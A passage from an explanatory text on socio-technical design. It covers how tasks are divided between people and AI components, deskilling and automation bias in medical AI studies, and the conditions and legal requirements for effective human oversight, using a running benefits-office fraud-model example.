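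There is more evidence for the individual methods than for the approach as a whole. Fieldwork changed one bank system and stopped another, and responsibility modelling exposed a gap in the Carlisle flood plan. But the people who developed the methods also reported these successes, and they did not compare them with what a competent engineer might have found by reading the plan carefully or spending an hour in the bank. The Carlisle result is probably the most convincing, because anyone can see that a box in the model has no name attached.

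McKay and colleagues provide one of the closer examples of socio-technical design inside an engineering process. They applied the vee model to the design of a customer service system run by several teams. In the vee model, engineers work down from needs to detailed design, then back up through testing, checking each level of the result against the matching level of the specification. This work shows that socio-technical design and systems engineering can share a process, but it is a single case and did not test the 2011 framework.

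The cost of socio-technical analysis may depend on who does it. *Leveraging socio-technical systems to tackle grand challenges* (2025), which covers recent applications such as human-robot teams and hybrid workplaces, treats expert facilitators as important to making the approach work. The Lancaster group had hoped that ordinary software engineers could do much of the analysis after a little guidance. If projects do need an expert, a benefits office with five caseworkers is unlikely to hire one for every software update.

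Researchers could at least measure Sommerville's time to value. They could compare similar purchases with and without fieldwork, counting the months until people used each system effectively and the changes needed after launch. Organisations rarely buy the same system twice, so a fair comparison would require many projects and considerable cooperation from vendors. The Lancaster team that might have organised such a comparison has largely dispersed, according to the University of St Andrews handbook.

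## Dividing tasks between people and AI components

A responsibility model can show that nobody in the benefits office has the job of noticing a bad update. The office still has to decide whether to give that job to a caseworker or a program. Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which tasks go to people, which to machines and which to both. They have followed several rules for it since the 1950s, and the choice of rule strongly affects the jobs people end up with.

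### Fitts's list and the leftovers

In 1951 a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed the strengths of people and machines for the designers of air traffic control. The group thought people were better than "present-day machines" at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from examples and exercising judgement. It thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying steady force, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. Designers took from this the rule that each task should go to whichever of the two does it better.

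A blunter rule is to automate as much as possible and give people whatever remains. Grote, Waefler and colleagues, in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, call this the leftover principle and link it to a belief that people are unreliable and cause malfunctions. They also describe a cost principle, which gives a task to the person or machine that does it more cheaply, ignoring things that are hard to price, such as know-how. In their view, both principles create people's jobs by accident. Fitts's rule can instead leave people with a task they cannot do. When a machine gets control of a process because people cannot control it well enough, they are usually left to supervise the machine, which may be just as hard.

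Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that comparing people with machines was a mistake. Once an engineer can describe a task precisely enough to make the comparison, someone can probably build a machine to do it, so people will keep losing the comparison. He proposed treating people and machines as complementary and designing for what they can do together.

Lists like Fitts's also go out of date, and AI has sped this up. Pattern recognition was on the human side in 1951, but software now helps read mammograms. Grote and colleagues credited people with solving ill-defined problems creatively and machines with solving well-defined ones. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled experiments with generative AI and found that people and AI performed about equally well at creating content, while AI was clearly better at making decisions. An office that divided its work by ability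 in 2023 would probably have to divide it again by now. Some reasons for giving a task to a person should last longer, such as a law that makes an official answerable for each refusal, or a need to keep staff in practice.

### The KOMPASS criteria

KOMPASS, a method developed in Switzerland, turns Jordan's idea into 18 criteria, at three levels, that a design team can use. The questions below apply them to the benefits office.

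| Level | Criterion | Question for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Person and machine | Process transparency | Can caseworkers understand and predict the flags? |
| | Dynamic coupling | Can they vary how closely their work follows the software's pace and order? |
| | Decision authority | Who can overrule a flag or move the threshold? |
| | Flexibility | Can a task pass between the model and a person? |
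| One person's task | Task completeness | Does one person plan, carry out and check a review? |
| | Planning and decisions | Is there anything to decide besides yes or no? |
| | Communication | Does the work involve discussing hard cases? |
| | Learning and development | Do caseworkers get better at it? |
| | Variety | Do they see different kinds of claim? |
| | Transparency of work flow | Do they know what happens before and after their part? |
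| | Influence over conditions | Do they have a say in targets and equipment? |
| | Temporal flexibility | Can they put a hard claim aside until the afternoon? |
| Work system | Task completeness | Does the group handle a claim from flag to decision? |
| | Independence | Can it work without waiting for others? |
| | Fit between disturbances and means | Can the people who face a problem act on it? |
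| | Polyvalence | Can members do one another's jobs? |
| | Group autonomy | Does the group divide up its own work? |
| | Boundary regulation | Do managers deal with the vendor and leave reviews to the group? |

The bad update violates the criterion on disturbances and means because the caseworkers could do nothing about the model. Most of the third level is familiar from the Durham mines. The first level is the main addition because it leads to requirements for the technology. A team that wants process transparency has to ask the vendor for it, whereas many older socio-technical projects accepted the machine as it was and reorganized the people who worked with it.

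A KOMPASS project has four phases: the team organises the project, experts analyse the existing work, the team examines its own assumptions about design, and the team derives requirements. Grote and colleagues use the criteria with some care, because experts who have a fixed idea of good work can provoke resistance and spoil a democratic discussion. They also concede that KOMPASS gives too little help with the links between tasks, and they combined it with a Dutch method for redesigning whole organisations. The criteria are not weighted, so a team that must give up either variety or independence has to debate which to give up.

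### Starting from the work

Cognitive work analysis leaves the allocation until late. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues developed its main ideas, and Kim Vicente set out the method in a 1999 book. It has five stages:

1. Describe the work on several levels, from its purposes down to physical objects.
2. Set out the decisions the work requires, whoever makes them.
3. List the strategies for making each one.
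4. Work out which people, groups or machines could do what.
5. Identify the skills that people will then need.

The top level describes the benefits office's purpose, which is to pay people what they are entitled to and to stop fraud. The next level lists measures of how well it does this, such as wrong refusals, fraudulent claims paid and days of waiting. The level below that covers the office's functions, which are sorting claims, gathering evidence, deciding, explaining and hearing appeals. The lowest levels cover the means of carrying out those functions, including scoring, phone calls, case files and the model.

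The analyst can now eliminate allocations that the limits of the work rule out. Caseworkers cannot sort the claims by reviewing all 1,000, because at 30 minutes each the reviews would take 500 hours and the caseworkers have 35. So either software sorts the claims or the office reviews a sample. The model sees only the claim data, so it cannot gather fresh evidence. If the law requires an official to answer for a refusal, the model cannot make the final decision. Several allocations remain, and the team has to choose between them on other grounds.

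As AI improves, this approach needs less revision than a list of abilities does. If the office acquires software that can phone claimants, one limit disappears and the analyst revises that line, but the purposes and the legal duty stay the same. In 2003 Neelam Naikar and colleagues described using the early stages of the analysis to design a crew for an Australian surveillance aircraft that was still being developed, so there was no crew to observe. The analysis is laborious, though, and there seems to be little evidence on whether it allocates tasks better than a quicker method.

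### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the leftover principle tends to defeat its own purpose. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and operators have to deal with those mistakes. Designers also leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

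Once a task is automated, the operator's job is mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a system in which little happens, and their attention fades within about half an hour. If the computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. To take over, an operator needs skills that fade without use and an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. By then, something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need a human least often, may need the most spending on operator training.

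She noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. The benefits office is in the same position. Its older caseworkers used to read every kind of claim but now read only suspicious ones, and a recruit may never learn what an ordinary honest claim looks like. If the model fails for a week, the caseworkers will have to pick out the suspicious claims from 1,000 a day themselves.

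Bainbridge suggested regular short periods of manual control, or practice on a simulator. The office could give each caseworker one randomly chosen unflagged claim to review each day. Five of these reviews would take up the two and a half hours left spare on a normal day.

### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence on AI and lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to point out growths on the screen. Once the software was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether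 it was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of patients were examined. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which may partly be a return to normal after a period of unusually high rates.

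The detection rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed without it a few months before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison had already become worse at working without it. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, both rates would have fallen with no loss of skill. The study cannot reliably separate these explanations.

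It would also be surprising if doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience forgot in three months how to spot a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software. Lapses in attention would still harm patients, but they would need a remedy other than retraining.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline in detection without AI, and the doctors who were good at the start stayed good. The study observed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Its evidence is limited to that centre and leaves out examinations by novices, whose skills may be most at risk.

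Patients seem to benefit while doctors are using the AI. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals where doctors got the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The study did not test what the doctors could do without the software. An accompanying editorial raised the concern that it could compensate for trainees' lack of skill and hide the problem until the software was taken away.

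### Are people and AI better together?

Designers who aim for complementarity usually hope that a person and an AI component together will outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most from before generative AI became common. It reported each result as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance measured in standard deviations.

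On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one experiment show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
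| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. Participants who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had little basis for overruling the AI.

Their 2026 update covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and finds the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). Fewer than one in ten of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. That comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because whichever of the two scored higher alone may have done so partly by luck.

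These results are a problem for the principle that people should always make the final decision. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. As AI gets better, more tasks will be like the hotel reviews. A benefits office may still want a person to decide, because claimants are entitled to an explanation from someone accountable, but it should not assume that this makes the decisions more accurate.

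Dividing a task between people and AI may work better than having both do all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate sub-tasks in advance, too few to show anything. In the update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, whether measured against people alone or against the better of people alone and AI alone. They call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

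### Reallocating the reading of mammograms

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a new division of labour on a large scale. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas.

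The software therefore determined which examinations a second radiologist would read, and radiologists still judged every image. If one examination in ten scores 10, radiologists make 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The actual reduction was about 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

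That 12% difference could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was not much worse, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met that limit. Radiologists were given a new reading scheme and marks on the images at the same time, so nobody can tell how many of the extra detections were due to the marks. This hardly matters to a hospital that plans to adopt the whole package, but it makes it much harder to draw a general lesson about how to divide tasks.

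AI can also triage mammograms so that radiologists read fewer of them. A Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, discussed in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), estimated that this could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Moving from two readers to one would save only 50%, so at least four in ten examinations would have no human reader. The paper also discusses a French study in which AI rechecked mammograms that radiologists had called normal or benign.

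In November 2026 England began a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every image, according to 张's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026).

### Ranking claims or confirming flags

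The benefits office could divide its work in two ways. In the confirming arrangement, the model marks 65 claims a day as probable fraud, and a caseworker checks the documents and accepts or rejects each verdict. In the ranking arrangement, the model ranks all 1,000 claims from most to least suspicious without giving a verdict. Caseworkers take the top 65 and five more at random from the rest, check the documents, call the claimants and decide.

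| | Confirming | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Time per claim | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Hours a day | 19.5 | 35 |
| Caseworkers needed | 3 | 5 |
| Frauds among the claims reviewed | 16 | 16, plus about one every nine weeks from the random five |
| Honest claimants reviewed | 49 | 54 |

Confirming costs two salaries less than ranking, and managers who look only at frauds caught will probably choose it. The case for ranking depends on what happens to the 49 honest people at the top of the list. If the phone call prevents a wrong refusal for one in ten of them, it spares about five people a day. Confirming also shows caseworkers the model's answer before they have formed their own, which may lead them to accept a wrong answer.

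Ranking does better on several KOMPASS criteria, including task completeness, planning and learning. It also divides the task more clearly, because the model sorts the claims, which people have no time to do, and people gather evidence that the model does not have. The MASAI radiologists worked in a broadly similar way, with software directing their attention while they made the judgements. Reading mammograms differs from checking benefit claims, however, partly because radiologists do not have to consider whether a patient is trying to deceive them.

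The random five give caseworkers some practice on ordinary claims, but they are a poor way to measure missed fraud. At one find every nine weeks, the office would need years to estimate the model's miss rate with any confidence. Ranking can also be unfair. A claimant in sixtieth place gets a review when every caseworker is at work, but may avoid one when a caseworker is ill and the others stop further up the list. Under confirming, that claim would wait until the next day.

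On balance, the ranking arrangement looks better if the office can pay for it. If the office can afford only three caseworkers, they could do 42 full reviews a day from the top of the list. That may be kinder to claimants than 65 quick confirmations, but it would let some frauds through.

### Allocations that shift during the work

Both arrangements fix the division of labour in advance. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) describes such "predetermined, static" allocation as typical of older computing. He expects people and AI systems, including intelligent robots, to divide tasks dynamically according to their strengths. A robot on an assembly line might take over more of the lifting as its human partner tires, then hand some back. Engineers call a system adaptive if the machine decides when to reassign tasks and adaptable if the person does.

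Shifting tasks between people and AI takes more coordination than a fixed division. It must be clear who currently has a task, and each side must be able to detect when the other is struggling and to refuse a handover. Xu expects AI systems to monitor their users' mental and physical state, and wants users to understand the system's state in return. For caseworkers, that could mean software that monitors their fatigue, which they may not welcome. Xu thinks current AI is not an effective collaborator and wants people to keep final authority. Xu also cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who doubts the idea of AI as a teammate and fears that it will lead to a loss of human control.

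Suppose the benefits office adopts an adaptive rule. Whenever there are more flagged claims than the caseworkers can review, the software pays the lowest-scoring ones without a review. With one caseworker off sick, the other four review 56 of the 65 flagged claims and the software pays the other nine, so nobody waits until the next day. At worst, the office pays about two fraudulent claims.

After the vendor's update, the model flags 114 claims, the caseworkers review 70, and the software pays the other 44, which may include up to six of the 16 flagged frauds. Because the rule keeps the queue from growing, it removes the most obvious sign that something is wrong. The office would have to show the caseworkers how many claims the software paid each day and require a person's approval once that number passes, say, ten.

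The Durham miners who rotated tasks kept their most experienced men in the critical places when conditions were worst. Automatic systems, by contrast, often run a process while it is easy and hand it over when it becomes difficult, to a person who may not have operated it for weeks.

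## Human oversight of AI output

Human oversight is an assigned role that gives a person the means to notice, question, correct or stop what an AI system does. If caseworkers in a benefits office keep the final decision, the office depends on them to catch the model's mistakes. A manager can create the role quickly by adding a line to a job description, but making it work takes longer because overseers need several things that a job description cannot supply.

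### What an overseer needs

| Need | In the benefits office | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The documents behind the claim, and a phone call to the claimant | Caseworkers have nothing to check the flag against |
| Competence | Knowledge of the benefit rules and of the model's usual mistakes | They read the right document and miss the point |
| Time | 30 minutes for each flag | They know what to check but skip the call |
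| Authority | Power to clear a claimant | They find the mistake and the refusal goes out anyway |
| Protection | No penalty for clearing many flags or missing a target | They find the mistake and keep quiet |
| Feedback | The results of appeals and later investigations | They repeat the same mistake for years |

Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another. A training course will not help a caseworker who has 18 minutes for a 30-minute review, and extra time will not help one whose manager reverses every clearance. Even if each of the six conditions is met in nine reviews out of ten, all six are met in only 53% of reviews, assuming the gaps are independent. Feedback is a partial exception, since a caseworker can review today's claim well without it. But without feedback nobody finds out which habits are bad, so competence eventually suffers.

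*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) draws a similar list of conditions from the philosophy of responsibility. It says an overseer is effective if and only if they have the ability to change what happens (causal power), enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), the ability to act on their own judgement (self-control) and the desire to do the job properly (fitting intentions). An exhausted caseworker, for example, may lack self-control. How much knowledge or power the overseer needs depends on the setting.

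Managers cannot give staff good intentions, but they can avoid eroding the ones staff already have. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds principles from work design to the four conditions, on the grounds that people are more likely to oversee well if their job is motivating and they see their contribution as meaningful. A caseworker who spends all day confirming flags to meet a target has little reason to care about each one.

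### Counting wrong penalties

A simple calculation shows how much these conditions matter to claimants. Let N be the number of honest people the model flags in a day, and let c be the clearing rate, the share of them whom caseworkers clear. The rest receive a wrong penalty, here a refusal.

wrong penalties = N × (1 − c)

Suppose caseworkers clear 90% of honest claimants when they have 30 minutes per flag, but only 70% when the vendor's update doubles the false flags and they have to hurry.

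- before the update: 49 × 0.10 = 4.9 wrong penalties a day
- after the update: 98 × 0.30 = 29.4 wrong penalties a day

Both clearing rates are assumptions. Under them, the update doubles the number of honest people under suspicion and triples each person's chance of a wrong refusal, so wrong refusals rise sixfold. If the office hired enough staff to keep the clearing rate at 90%, there would be about ten wrong penalties a day instead of 29.

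Caseworkers can also make the opposite mistake and clear real fraud. In the table, the assumed rate of this mistake is 10% of flagged frauds for careful caseworkers and 30% for hurried ones.

| Caseworkers | Honest claimants refused | Frauds cleared | Flags overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every flag | 49 | 0 | 0% |
| Clear everyone | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| Review carefully | 4.9 | 1.6 | 70% |
| Hurry, after the update | 29.4 | 4.8 | 64% |

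Caseworkers could reach a perfect clearing rate by clearing everyone, so the office has to measure both how often they clear people they shouldn't and how often they fail to clear people they should. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that tests of people who work with AI should count the correct output they leave alone as well as the errors they catch.

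The share of flags overturned is easier to collect, but it would probably mislead managers. Careful caseworkers overturn 70% of flags, which may look like obstruction. After the update, the share of false flags rises from 75% to 86%, yet the share overturned falls to 64%, which makes the model appear to have improved. Caseworkers who had stayed careful would have overturned 79%.

To estimate the clearing rate properly, the office could slip two old claims that proved to be honest into each day's queue. After 50 working days it would have 100 results, enough to tell a clearing rate of 90% from one of 70%. The extra reviews would take at most one of the two and a half hours left over on a normal day, but no time is left over after the update, when the office most needs the answer. Caseworkers can't usefully phone someone about a claim from three years ago, so the test would cover only their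 reading of the documents.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A caseworker who refuses an honest claimant because the model flagged the claim makes an error of commission. Caseworkers are likely to make errors of omission on the four frauds a day that the model misses, because hardly anybody looks at unflagged claims.

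Wrong suggestions from an AI system can mislead even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%. The correct suggestions at the start may have led the radiologists to trust the system, but a real system that is usually right would do the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study of dermatologists whose accuracy also fell when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

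People sometimes leave AI errors uncorrected because correcting them takes extra work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took more effort, or if they already thought well of AI. Suppose the benefits office's software requires a written justification for clearing a claimant but not for refusing one. The extra writing would then push tired caseworkers towards refusal dozens of times a day. Requiring two sentences for either decision would remove that pressure.

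People do not necessarily lose the bias after using a bad system. In an experiment described by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when given an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Looking for evidence does not always help people catch an AI system's errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system that they knew was usually right. None of the methods tested gave an overall advantage. In one study, seeing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was wrong. But in the other, people who researched the question online became more confident in the AI's answer, including when it was wrong. A caseworker who phones a claimant to confirm a suspicion may also become more confident in a mistaken one, because a nervous pause can sound like guilt. Requiring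 caseworkers to write down the best innocent explanation before they call might help.

### Overseers and discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct a model that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI and others from one designed to be fair, and both groups were equally likely to follow them. Gaudeul and colleagues reported this rate as 55% in an earlier abstract.

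The overseers rejected nearly half of the recommendations, so they weren't approving everything automatically, but they were no more likely to reject the discriminatory system's advice than the fair system's. One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single decision. A banker who turns down one foreign applicant may have a good reason, and the pattern appears only when somebody counts a few hundred applicants by nationality. Caseworkers reviewing one flag at a time have the same problem with seasonal workers. More authority or training would not solve it, because they would still lack the totals they need to see the pattern.

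Replacing the discriminatory AI with the fair one reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Improving the model therefore helped more than adding a person, but not enough. Interviews also pointed to a problem with intentions, because participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of hiring decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together.

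### When oversight works

More encouragingly, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts four studies that found no automation bias, against nine that found it. All four used experts on tasks that matched their own work. Five of those nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the decisions. Where experts did show bias on a realistic task, it was much weaker.

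The radiologists don't fit this pattern, since reading mammograms is their job. The reason may be that a radiologist who doubted the AI could look at the image again but had no other source to consult.

A case from child protection supports this. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible neglect use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. For a time, a software fault gave them wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they did not depend on the score. This is probably the best evidence that oversight can work in the benefits office, because it concerns real decisions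 by public employees. It also suggests that the office should cut other steps before it cuts the phone call to the claimant.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, defined automation bias as switching from one's own answer to match wrong advice. It found rates of only 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Dratsch and colleagues measured something different, so the gap between the two studies doesn't measure the benefit of answering first.

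Caseworkers in the benefits office inevitably know something about the model's output, because nearly every claim in their queue has a flag. The software could still hide the score and the reasons until the caseworker records a provisional decision.

Explanations can help or hinder human oversight of AI output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and did not improve accuracy beyond showing the answer and the AI's confidence. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a caseworker who sees the flag "two employers reported wages for the same week" can check the relevant document in a minute. The flag "unusual pattern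 of earnings" sounds just as authoritative but doesn't tell the caseworker what to check.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that governments rely far too much on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that call for it. He argues that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms by giving a false sense of security and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

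This could happen in the benefits office. A ministry hesitates to buy a model because three in four of its flags are wrong. The vendor replies that a caseworker will review every flag, and the ministry signs the contract. When newspapers report the wrong refusals, the vendor says its model only makes recommendations, and the ministry says a trained official made each decision. The caseworkers get the blame, even though they chose neither the model nor the 18 minutes.

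Overseers may not feel responsible. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those who had one. In an office, overseers could be formally responsible while nobody feels responsible.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

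The strength of the objection depends on what the office would have done without reviewers. If it would have used the model anyway, even hurried caseworkers save about 69 of the 98 honest people from refusal each day. If it would not have used the model, the promise of review helped to cause the other 29 refusals. Green's critics tend to assume that the model will be used with or without review, while Green tends to assume that somebody could still reject it. Green is probably closer to the truth until an office buys the model, after which the critics probably are.

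Defenders of oversight can also reply that the evidence is less bleak than Green suggests, citing Allegheny County. But Green's proposal would permit oversight supported by evidence, so an office that had tested its caseworkers on old claims might well be allowed to use them as reviewers. Another reply is that a human reviewer is worth having for reasons other than accuracy, since a claimant can explain things to a caseworker and demand reasons from one. That seems right, although it does little for a claimant who is treated courteously but wrongly refused.

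Institutional oversight also has weaknesses. The people who approve a system also need information, competence, time and the power to refuse, and those at a public meeting may have less of these than a caseworker does. Approval before adoption would not have caught the vendor's update unless each update also needed approval.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists some uses that govern access to essential public services as high-risk, so the fraud model would probably count.

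Article 14 deals with design and falls mainly on the provider, here the vendor. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the vendor must supply the system in such a way that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
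- intervene, or stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, here the benefits office, to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The office must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell claimants that it uses AI to help decide their claims. If it has reason to think the model presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the model and inform the vendor and the authorities. This duty would cover a bad update only if somebody noticed the problem.

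None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as access to public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office starts using its model before December 2027, it may have until August 2030 to comply. An update that doubles the false flags might end this grace period early if regulators consider it a significant design change.

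The same amendment softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### The supporting standards

The Act leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the first such standard for high-risk AI reached that stage in October 2026. It covers quality management, not oversight.

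The oversight standard was still a draft in autumn 2026. The German standards body DIN published an English version in August and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes headings on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and the technical means to disregard, override or reverse an output. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure that lets delayed AI standards skip the usual final vote if the comment stage goes well, so this one may not take much longer. International guidance is also being drafted, and DIN opened the draft, *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), for comment until February 2026.

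### The law against the list of needs

| Need | What Articles 14 and 26 require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can understand, monitor and interpret the system | Evidence from outside the model, such as the phone call |
| Competence | Competence and training | Any test of whether overseers catch mistakes |
| Time | Nothing explicit | Whether "necessary support" includes enough hours |
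| Authority | Power to override or stop the system | A say over how many flags arrive |
| Protection | Nothing explicit | Targets that punish careful reviewers |
| Feedback | Logs, and reports to the vendor about problems | Telling caseworkers how their past decisions turned out |

The Act covers overseers' authority and understanding of the model better than their time, protection and feedback. Engineers can build the first two into a product, but the other three depend on managers and budgets, and Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is also rather weak, since the more promising remedies in the experiments changed what people did, for example by making them decide before seeing the AI's output, instead of relying on a warning.

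Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and five caseworkers probably cannot do that with 114 flags a day. A strict regulator could therefore find the oversight inadequate, while a lenient one might accept a training certificate and an override button. The draft standard's headings on overload and on testing for automation bias suggest some awareness of the problem, but a vendor that follows the standard fully still does not control how many caseworkers the office employs.

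## Hazard analysis that covers people, management and software

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone uses it. A benefits office can refuse dozens of honest claimants a day even though its model meets the contract, its computer unit installs every update promptly and its caseworkers review every flag. Older methods would probably miss this case because they are designed to find parts that fail.

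### Accidents in which nothing fails

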